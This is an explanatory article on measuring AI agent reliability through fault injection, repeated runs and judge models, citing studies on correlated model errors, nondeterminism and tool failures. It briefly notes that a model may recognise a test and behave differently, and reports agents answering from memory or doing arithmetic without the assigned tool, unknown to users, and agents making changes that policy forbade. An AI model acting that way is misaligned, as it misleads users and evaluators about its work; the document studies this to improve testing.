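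Anthropic's defences were much like Netflix's, with benchmarks, spot checks and releases to a small canary group, but they missed these problems. The evaluations were too noisy, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

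The routing was also "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again. Some users had persistent trouble while others saw nothing wrong. ChAP keeps each viewer in one group on purpose, but at Anthropic the same effect only made the reports contradictory, because nobody knew there were two groups to compare.

Chaos engineers could inject a fault like the first one without knowing how the model works, by sending 1% of requests to badly configured servers and checking whether an alarm goes off. The experiment would be useful only if the alarm measured the quality of answers, because every request would still get a reply. Anthropic had developed more sensitive evaluations by the time it wrote its account, and it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

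### The arithmetic of redundancy

When one server crashes, its identical copy on another machine is probably still running, whether or not the servers run a model. But copies of a model have the same weights, so if one copy answers a question wrongly, the others are likely to as well.

Suppose a system puts a yes-or-no question to three copies and takes the majority answer. Each copy is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies or all three are wrong:

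3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

If three copies of a model each err 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.725% of the time, about a seventh of the error rate of one copy. If the three copies always err together, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, and the second and third copies add cost without reducing errors.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose every copy gets the same 2% of questions wrong and errs independently on the rest, for a total error rate of 5% per copy. The majority is then wrong about 2.3% of the time. Almost all of this comes from the shared errors, which adding more copies would not remove.

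For two components, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. Components with error rates of 10% and 5% would both err 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and at most 5% of the time, if the second erred only when the first did. An engineer who knows only the two error rates could be wrong about the joint rate by a factor of ten.

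### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs.

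Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a weak grasp of geometry rather than an unclear specification.

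Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and might not apply to others. They found N-version programming less reliable than the theory predicted, but did not call it useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two complained of inaccurate statements about their work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models often made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three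 points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very poor program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173. Voting dealt well with that program, but it could do little when two members of a group shared a mistake. Another 18 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, many of them on the same inputs, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

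### How strongly do language models' errors correlate?

Different language models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

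Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such correlations do to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

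effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of judges. With this level of correlation, even a very large panel could not exceed about 2.6 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. The panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%.

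The models' errors may be correlated because some questions are hard. As models improve, their remaining errors will concentrate on the hardest or worst-written questions, so the correlation could rise even if the models shared no misconceptions. Kohli checked this by using disagreement among 100 human annotators as a measure of difficulty, and it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. A question can be easy for people and hard for models, though, so this result doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause, and the models' votes aren't independent under either explanation.

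Choosing models from different companies doesn't help much either. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because, by their formula, the joint error rate also depends on how often each model is wrong, so a partner that is different but less accurate may be no improvement. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single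 model scored 90.5%.

### Retries and fallbacks

A retry helps if the second attempt has a good chance of succeeding where the first failed. Two models can both be right 95% of the time, even though one has a 5% chance of error each time it answers any question and the other always gets the same one question in 20 wrong. If a reliable check catches each wrong answer and triggers one retry, the first model's error rate falls to 0.25%, while the second's stays at 5%. Both would score about the same on an ordinary test, but asking each question several times would show the difference.

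It is hard to check reliably whether a learned model has given a wrong answer. Netflix's programs retry after an error or a timeout, but a wrong answer causes neither. If an agent has already booked the wrong flight, repeating the request may also leave the customer with two tickets.

Falling back on a different model works only when that model is right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics questions. On 17 questions (5.2%), every model was wrong, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers could not have scored above 94.8%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key or the automatic grader would also look like a mistake shared by every model. Chen had already re-marked all the answers after finding that an earlier grader misjudged wordy models.

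Choosing the right model in advance was also difficult. In a smaller test with 15 models, Chen gave GPT-5-mini each question with a summary of every model's strengths and asked it to choose one. It always chose the model with the best overall score, so the result was the same as using that model alone.

Zhou and colleagues had more success with another kind of fallback. In one arrangement of agents, the agent that made the final decision received the evidence both through a checker and directly from the agent that had gathered it. Compared with arrangements with only one route, this rescued 19% to 27% of the tasks that faults had caused to fail. Replacing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%, presumably because a different model still cannot use evidence that never arrived. The experiment's design partly explains the result, since the researchers disturbed only one of the two routes. Their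 follow-up tests confirmed that the protection fails when the same fault reaches every route.

### Knowing the correct output

Netflix could count video starts instead of writing a complete specification, because a person who presses play almost certainly wants the video to start. Some tasks for language models can be checked in a similar way, by running a program's tests or confirming that a booking has the right date. Many others, such as summarising a contract, have no single correct output, and the instructions are often vague.

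Hui and colleagues found that developers scatter descriptions of what their agents should do across prompts, code comments and configuration files. They needed an oracle, a procedure that decides whether an outcome was right, so they had one language model assemble these descriptions into a specification. A second model looked for violations of the specification, and a third checked those findings.

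A model used as an oracle may share the mistakes of the model under test. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Kraishan used a model to decide whether agents had noticed a fault, and compared its verdicts with a person's on 92 runs. The two agreed on 85.9% of the runs, which is enough to show a large difference between two kinds of fault but would not be enough to show a small one.

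Researchers can sometimes do without an oracle. Kraishan compared the final state after a fault with the state the same model reached in a clean run. This comparison shows whether the fault changed the outcome, but a model that books the wrong flight both with and without the fault would count as having recovered.

### Reacting to the test

A server handles a request in the same way whether the sender is a customer or a tester. A language model, however, often receives an injected fault as text, and it might recognise the test from details such as a made-up error message in the wrong format or a customer with an implausible name. Kraishan did not mention the experiment in the agents' instructions, but a model could still recognise the test and behave differently because of it.

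### Is this just evaluation or red-teaming?

Fault experiments on language models overlap with the extensive testing that AI developers already do, but they support different conclusions. In evaluation, developers give a model a set of tasks and score the results. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

| | Evaluation | Red-teaming | Fault experiment |
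|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The task | The attack | A fault, while the task stays the same |
| What researchers measure | The share of tasks done correctly | Whether an attack succeeds | The difference between runs with and without the fault |
| What they can conclude | How well the system does these tasks in normal conditions | That a certain attack works, but not that no other would | How much harm this fault does to this system, and whether its protections work |

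Iannillo and colleagues ran each of 25 tasks without the injector, with the injector in place but changing nothing, and with faults. The second condition separates the effect of the faults from any effect of the injector itself. The average score for completing the task, out of ten, was 8.08 with the idle injector and 3.23 with faults. An ordinary evaluation, in which the tools work, would have produced only a score close to 8.08.

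Iannillo and colleagues also excluded deliberate attacks. They chose faults in proportion to the problems reported in 1,774 public MCP projects, rather than looking for the most damaging reply a tool could give, as a red-teamer would. This makes the experiment more relevant to everyday operation. The mix of faults is still not fully realistic, because people report persistent faults more often than brief ones, and 91% of the injected faults were permanent. They therefore call it a stress profile.

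Fault experiments can also help explain a failure. An ordinary score doesn't distinguish between an agent that overlooked the problem and one that noticed it but couldn't work around it. Kraishan recorded these cases separately because they need different repairs. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes 275 runs of five agent systems, with ten kinds of fault and fault-free runs on the same inputs. The researchers know which fault they caused in each run, so they can check whether a diagnostic method identifies it.

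The objection is still partly right. Most of this research injects faults into benchmark tasks on test systems, so it is a form of evaluation with a control group added. Kraishan's tasks came from an existing benchmark, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies chaos engineering to agents, is itself a benchmark. It lists five of the six earlier benchmarks it compares as having no fault injection and the sixth as having partial fault injection, so combining benchmarks with fault injection is fairly new. Fault experiments also depend on evaluation to measure their steady state. Netflix could count video starts, but a team that runs an agent has to score the agent's work to tell whether a fault made that work worse.

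## How can normal behaviour be measured when it varies from run to run?

An agent's steady state is a range of results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems and changed nothing between runs. Across the twelve set-ups, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A drop of three points after an injected fault could therefore be ordinary variation.

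Netflix had a milder version of this problem because video starts also fluctuate, and ChAP handled it by comparing two groups of viewers. The same approach works for agents, but a team testing an agent usually has to pay for every run, whereas Netflix got its data from customers' ordinary viewing.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The obvious source of variation is sampling, the random choice of each next word. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so in theory the same request always gets the same answer.

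Language models often give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should make their output repeatable. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

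The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same sum every time, so rounding alone doesn't explain the variation. He found that the order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which depends on how heavily other users are using it. The effect on each probability is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable words ranks first, and all the later text depends on that word.

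He rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the total time from 26 seconds to 42. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that runs models has begun to include such calculations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can also change answers, so a result may not repeat on different machines.

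Small differences between an agent's runs can grow because each action affects the next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which a model had to add a function to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens, then differed by a few words. In one run, it searched the file it assumed was the right one, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

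Turning sampling off by setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents' scores more consistent, and it cut one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Tests run at temperature zero therefore don't measure how a product sold at another setting will perform.

Agents have further sources of variation. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists tools that return different results, workflows that the model decides on as it goes, and automatic retries. Customers also phrase the same request differently, so inputs would vary even if the agent were perfectly repeatable.

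### From one success to many

Someone who relies on an agent every day needs to know how often it succeeds every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the probability that all of k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on every attempt, then

pass^10 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

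If a fault lowers the chance of success on a single attempt from 95% to 90%, pass^10, the chance that ten attempts all succeed, falls from about 60% to about 35%.

This multiplication works only if all the tasks are equally hard. An agent that always fails the same five tasks out of 100 and always passes the rest scores 95% both on single attempts and on pass^10.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one agent that succeeded on 63.5% of single attempts. Raising that rate to the fifth power gives a pass^5 of about 10%, but the measured figure was 49.1%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and Kimi-K3 on 57.4%, a gap of nine points. On pass^20, Claude scored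 47.5% and Kimi 17.6%, a gap of 30 points.

To estimate pass^k, engineers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

estimated pass^k for one task = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten runs, and 36 of them avoid the failed run, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.8. The estimate of pass^10 from the same ten runs is zero, because one failure rules it out. As *Bank-World* (2026) points out, pass^k predicts future success only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays the same. An overloaded server that spoils a whole afternoon's attempts would break the first condition.

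An average score can stay steady while results on individual tasks vary a lot. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent through 32 scenarios five times. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but the agent passed 16 of the scenarios in only some runs and another 15 every time.

Some of those 15 tasks will probably fail later even without an injected fault, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will pass it five times out of five about a third of the time. Engineers who inject faults only into tasks like these, so that failures stand out, need new control runs and can't reuse the runs they used to choose the tasks.

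### How many runs are enough?

Engineers can estimate how many runs they need in each group from the two success rates they want to tell apart, p₁ and p₂:

runs per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives a two-sided test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Change to detect | Runs per group |
|---|---|
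| Success falls from 95% to 80% | about 70 |
| Success falls from 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| Success falls from 95% to 94% | about 8,200 |
| A bad act rises from 1% to 2% of runs | about 2,300 |
| A bad act rises from 0.1% to 0.2% of runs | about 23,500 |

Rare bad acts, such as deleting a customer's records, take the most runs to study. Even with 23,500 runs in each group, engineers would expect only about 24 bad acts in the control group and 47 in the experimental group.

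Runs with no harmful acts only put an upper limit on how often an agent does harm. An agent that does something harmful in 1% of runs has a roughly 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 runs without doing it. After 300 clean runs, an engineer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is far below. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean runs.

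These figures assume that the runs are independent, but repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. Li and colleagues allow for this by estimating the uncertainty from resampled whole tasks, with all 20 attempts at each. For Claude Opus 5, the standard error was 1.91 points, whereas it would have been about 0.47 if all 10,140 attempts had been independent. The estimate of the model's average success was therefore only as precise as one from about 610 independent attempts. Adding new tasks would have reduced the standard error, but running the same tasks another 20 times would barely have changed it.

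### Pairing the runs

An engineer can measure a fault's effect more reliably by running the same tasks with and without the fault. Hard tasks then count equally against both groups, and only tasks whose outcomes differ between the two provide evidence about the fault.

Suppose again that success falls from 95% to 90%. If 6.5% of tasks succeed only without the fault and 1.5% only with it, about 250 pairs are enough, compared with 430 separate runs per group. If the outcomes within each pair are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number of runs needed. Iannillo and colleagues paired their runs by task and by random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. The seed fixed the fault injector's choices, but the model's answers could still vary.

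Engineers should also compare two groups that both receive no fault. If these groups differ as much as the control and experimental groups do, the apparent effect of the fault is probably noise. This comparison also checks the statistical method. If the false-alarm rate is set at 5%, about one in 20 fault-free comparisons should appear significant. If many more do, the method is probably treating repeated attempts at one task as independent. Iannillo and colleagues found no significant difference between their two fault-free conditions in 18 tests.

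### Deciding whether a run succeeded

All these calculations require an oracle, which is a way to tell success from failure. Researchers commonly check the final state of the system, check that reworded requests lead to the same result, or ask a model to judge.

After each run, Li and colleagues' software checks the final state of the databases for wrong, missing or extra changes. The agent can take any steps as long as it changes the right records and no others. This check would catch an agent that booked a flight for the 21st instead of the 12th, even if the agent reported success.

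Someone has to write the correct answer for each task beforehand, and may get it wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an earlier finding that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* contained errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. They used only the other 26, on which the agents' accuracy was much higher. In a fault experiment, a task with a wrong answer key tends to fail in both groups, which favours neither group but makes the fault's effect harder to see.

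A correct final state can also hide a broken rule, for example if an agent changes the right booking without checking the customer's identity.

When nobody knows the right answer to a request, testers can reword the request and check that the agent produces the same result. For example, "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should leave the same records behind. Software engineers call such a test metamorphic. An agent that makes the same mistake both times will still pass. The new wording must also keep the meaning, which is hard to guarantee when a language model writes it.

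**Asking a model to judge.** A judge model can read any transcript, so engineers can use it where neither of the other checks is practical. Its reliability varies widely. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5, following detailed marking criteria, agreed with a person on 96% of decisions. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges misclassified 9% to 24% of runs in which agents operated phone apps.

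A judge can be consistent and still wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested oracles on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the final-state check only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had made a change that company policy forbade. The judge passed either 10 or all 11 of these, depending on the version.

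A stronger judge still passed six of the 11. When Im gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple rule that checked only whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred also caught all 11, without using a model, but it would accept a flight on the wrong day. Eleven cases are too few to rank the oracles precisely, but they are enough to show that the first judge missed most forbidden changes of this kind.

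A judge's mistakes also increase the number of runs an experiment needs. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones, with or without the fault. If the true success rate falls from 95% to 90%, the judged rate falls only from 91.25% to 87.5%. Detecting this smaller drop takes about 1,060 runs per group instead of 430.

If engineers know these two error rates, they can correct the result:

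true success rate = (judged rate − share of failures accepted) ÷ (share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted)

For the faulty group this gives (0.875 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.90, as it should.

The correction can mislead, though, if the judge's error rates differ between the two groups. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on successive versions of coding agents with the results of running the code. The judges accepted failed work more often when it came from more capable agents. Correcting the new versions' scores with error rates from the old ones raised the typical error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. In a separate customer-service test, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a habit that had no effect on the outcome.

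An injected fault may leave error messages in the transcript that make a judge harsher on runs that eventually succeed, which would make the fault look more harmful than it is. Engineers should check a random sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, both from runs with the fault and from runs without it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends random audits, because error rates measured on one agent don't generally apply to another.

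### ReliabilityBench

In *ReliabilityBench*, published in January 2026, Aayush Gupta combined repeated runs, reworded requests and injected faults in one measure, which he called a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks, when requests are reworded to degree ε and tools suffer faults of intensity λ

At ε = 0 the wording is unchanged. At 0.1 the software swaps in synonyms, reorders conditions and changes date formats. At 0.2 it also paraphrases, adds irrelevant details and has the customer correct themselves partway through. At λ = 0 the tools work normally, and at 0.2 about one tool call in six has a fault. These include timeouts, incomplete or outdated data, and rate limits, which block calls made too often.

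Gupta wrote 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and checked the final state after each run. He tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and actions, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. He ran each task twice with each design at every combination of three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, for 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested different faults separately, bringing the total to 1,280.

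| Comparison | Success rates | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original wording and ε = 0.2 | 96.9% and 88.1% | 155 and 141 of 160 |
| GPT-4o, original wording and ε = 0.2 | 95.0% and 88.8% | 152 and 142 of 160 |
| ReAct and Reflexion with Gemini, ε = 0.2 | 90.0% and 86.3% | 72 and 69 of 80 |
| Timeouts only and rate limits only | 98.8% and 93.8% | 79 and 75 of 80 |
| Mixed faults and rate limits only | 96.3% and 93.8% | 77 and 75 of 80 |

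Gupta concluded that rewording makes agents noticeably less reliable, that simpler agents handle stress better, and that rate limits do the most harm. GPT-4o did no better than Gemini overall but cost 82 times as much. When rewording and faults were combined, Gemini's success rate fell to 84.0%.

The effect of rewording is the best supported of these findings. If all the runs were independent, a drop from 155 to 141 successes would be very unlikely by chance. But each count comes from only 20 tasks, run eight times each, so two tasks that always failed after rewording could account for the whole drop. GPT-4o's similar decline adds little support, because it was tested on the same tasks.

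The other differences are too small to interpret. ReAct beat Reflexion by three runs out of 80, and runs with rate limits did worse than runs with mixed faults by two. ReAct also recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a gap that could easily be chance. With 80 runs per group and a normal success rate of 95%, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a fault only if the fault lowers the success rate to about 81% or lower.

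Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Gupta gives 96.88% both as Gemini's average for the original wording and as its result with neither rewording nor faults. The second result comes from 80 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 80 gives 96.88%.

Two attempts per task are also too few to measure consistency well, since they give pass^1 and pass^2 but not whether an agent can succeed ten times in a row. Gupta advises developers to expect 70% to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but he didn't test any system in production. Both models were already old when the paper appeared, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

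The finding about rewording has some independent support. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from 2026, with five runs and five rewordings of each task. Most models coped well with the injected faults, but many were still sensitive to wording.

ReliabilityBench is therefore more useful for its design than for its rankings, and a larger version would not need many more runs. If timeouts and rate limits really lead to success rates of 99% and 94%, about 220 independent runs with each fault would probably be enough to show the difference. All 1,280 runs cost about $10. Writing more tasks would take more effort, because each needs its own starting data and check of the result.

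## What do AI agents do when tools, model replies or messages fail?

The agents in *ReliabilityBench* completed most of their tasks even when about one tool call in six had a fault. Agents do much worse when the faults last. When Iannillo and colleagues injected faults that mostly persisted for the whole run, the average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23.

In 2026, other researchers deliberately damaged the replies that agents receive from their underlying models and the messages they receive from other agents. Together, the studies suggest that agents cope better with faults that come with an error message or other clear signal than with replies that look complete but aren't. They also suggest, on weaker evidence, that how engineers connect agents matters more than which model the agents use.

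### When tools fail

MCP-Injector, the program that Iannillo and colleagues placed between agents and their tools, can inject six kinds of fault. To choose a realistic mix, the researchers studied failures in public software that offers tools through MCP. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 such projects and took up to 200 recent discussion threads from each, consisting of bug reports and proposed code changes. They filtered these down to 57,240 threads, then used GPT-4o to record what kind of failure each described, if any, and how long it lasted. As a check, two researchers labelled 117 threads by hand and reported high agreement.

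About three-quarters of the threads described no failure. The final mix comes from the 13,824 failures whose kind and duration were both clear:

| Fault | What MCP-Injector does | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| No reply | Leaves the agent waiting | 8.2% |
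| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data, such as a number instead of text | 4.0% |
| Delayed reply | Waits 30 seconds before returning the result | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes one character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

A fault mix based on bug reports contains too many lasting faults, as noted earlier, and probably too many that produce error messages. Users can paste an error message into a report, but they may never notice a wrong exchange rate. The shares are also based on the number of reports, not tool calls, so a bug that spoils a million calls may count no more than one that spoils ten.

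Permanent faults make up about nine-tenths of the mix and have a large effect on the results. MCP-Injector draws one fault from the mix at an agent's first tool call, and a permanent fault then affects every later call to every tool. If it draws a permanent explicit error while an agent is planning a trip, for example, the hotel search and the map both return errors, and so does every retry. More than half of the runs with faults had this kind of error, and in those runs an agent could complete its task only if it already knew the answer. Temporary faults, which a retry might overcome, made up only 9 of the 1,905 faults injected.

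Iannillo and colleagues used two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They ran each model in three frameworks (the software that manages an agent's loop) and under three conditions: no fault injector, an idle one and an active one.

25 tasks × 3 repetitions × 3 frameworks × 2 models × 3 conditions = 1,350 runs

GPT-4o-mini scored each finished run five times and the researchers took the median. A run that didn't finish scored zero.

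Agents still completed most runs when faults were injected, 88% to 97% depending on the framework and model, compared with 95% to 100% when the injector was idle. But on tasks that an agent finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57% with faults. Monitoring only for crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage, because the agents usually gave a worse answer instead of stopping.

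The scores don't show whether an agent behaved sensibly, though. One agent with broken map tools told the user that it couldn't query them, offered to try another approach, and scored zero. Another lost access to its list of events, answered a question about upcoming AI conferences from memory, and scored 9.4. A third did unit conversions itself instead of calling the tool it had been given, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Its arithmetic was apparently correct, but a user who needed figures from that tool couldn't have known that the agent hadn't used it.

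Faults do not cause most of these answers without tool evidence. Iannillo and colleagues counted 27 in the 450 runs in the faulty condition and 21 in the 450 runs with an idle injector. They also found that 55 of the runs in the faulty condition never received a fault, in many cases because the agent made no tool call. Without those 55 runs, the score would have fallen by 67% instead of 60%.

### What agents try next

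The frameworks differed in what happened immediately after a faulty call:

| Framework | Called another tool | Called the same tool again | Stopped calling tools and answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent from MCP-Bench, a benchmark | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

These behaviors follow from how each framework works. The MCP-Bench agent plans a new set of tool calls every round, so after a fault it plans a different set. The other two stop as soon as the model writes a message with no tool call, so the easiest response to a fault is to give an answer.

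In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the agents never worked out that a fault was permanent. They usually guessed that they had filled in a parameter wrongly, changed it slightly and tried again. One agent pricing a car noted that all three of its tools had denied access and that it could stop, but kept trying until it ran out of turns. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in the longest case it retried 12 times. Programmers of ordinary services prevent this by limiting retries in the code, but these frameworks left the decision to the model.

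Agents made an average of 7.5 faulty calls per run when the tools permanently returned incorrect output, compared with 4.2 when the tools returned errors. Calls that returned incorrect output appeared to succeed, so the agents had little reason to stop using the tools.

### Did the larger model cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues concluded that the larger of the two models they tested was no more fault tolerant than the smaller one. With faults injected, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%. About half of that gap existed without faults, and the rest could be chance. In the runs that finished, the larger model's answers scored higher, at 3.68 against 3.26. If unfinished runs count as zero, the larger model is still slightly ahead, averaging about 3.35 against 3.12.

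The researchers mainly compared what share of its fault-free score each model kept when faults were injected. They found almost no difference, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference extends about 0.38 in either direction. That is nearly as large as the average share the agents kept, about 0.40 (3.23 ÷ 8.08), so the experiment can't rule out a large difference between the models.

The test also gave the larger model little chance to do better, because no model can get the missing data if every tool returns an error on every call. A fairer test of size would use brief faults, which an agent can wait out, or slightly wrong values, which it might spot. Both models came from one family and ran on one desktop computer, with a fairly low limit on how much text they could process at once. That limit may have hurt the larger model more, because it wrote longer outputs.

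### When the model's reply is damaged

Gou Tan and colleagues built AgentChaos to damage the replies an agent gets from its model. Most agents send requests over the internet to a company that runs the model, and AgentChaos alters the reply before the agent receives it. ASE, a leading software engineering conference, accepted their paper for 2026, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites it. The project's web page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, gives results for version 0.1.0 of the software, and the final paper may revise them.

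The software injects six kinds of fault. A reply can turn into an error message, time out, come back empty, stop after 30% of its length, contain garbled characters, or arrive in the wrong format. Each fault can affect either the text of the reply or the tool call in it, and can occur once, on every call, on a random 30% of calls, or on the first three calls. This makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 set-ups. Another eight set-ups imitate more complicated problems, such as a stale copy of an earlier reply, and nine vary when the fault occurs during the task, for a total of 65.

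The developers tested five agent systems, four of which use several agents and answered questions in programming, mathematics and general knowledge. The table below gives the average drop, in percentage points, in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| System | Structure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
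| MapCoder | A pipeline of five agents | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | A debate among four agents | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | A conversation between an agent that writes code and one that runs it | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Four agents that revise their work in rounds | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

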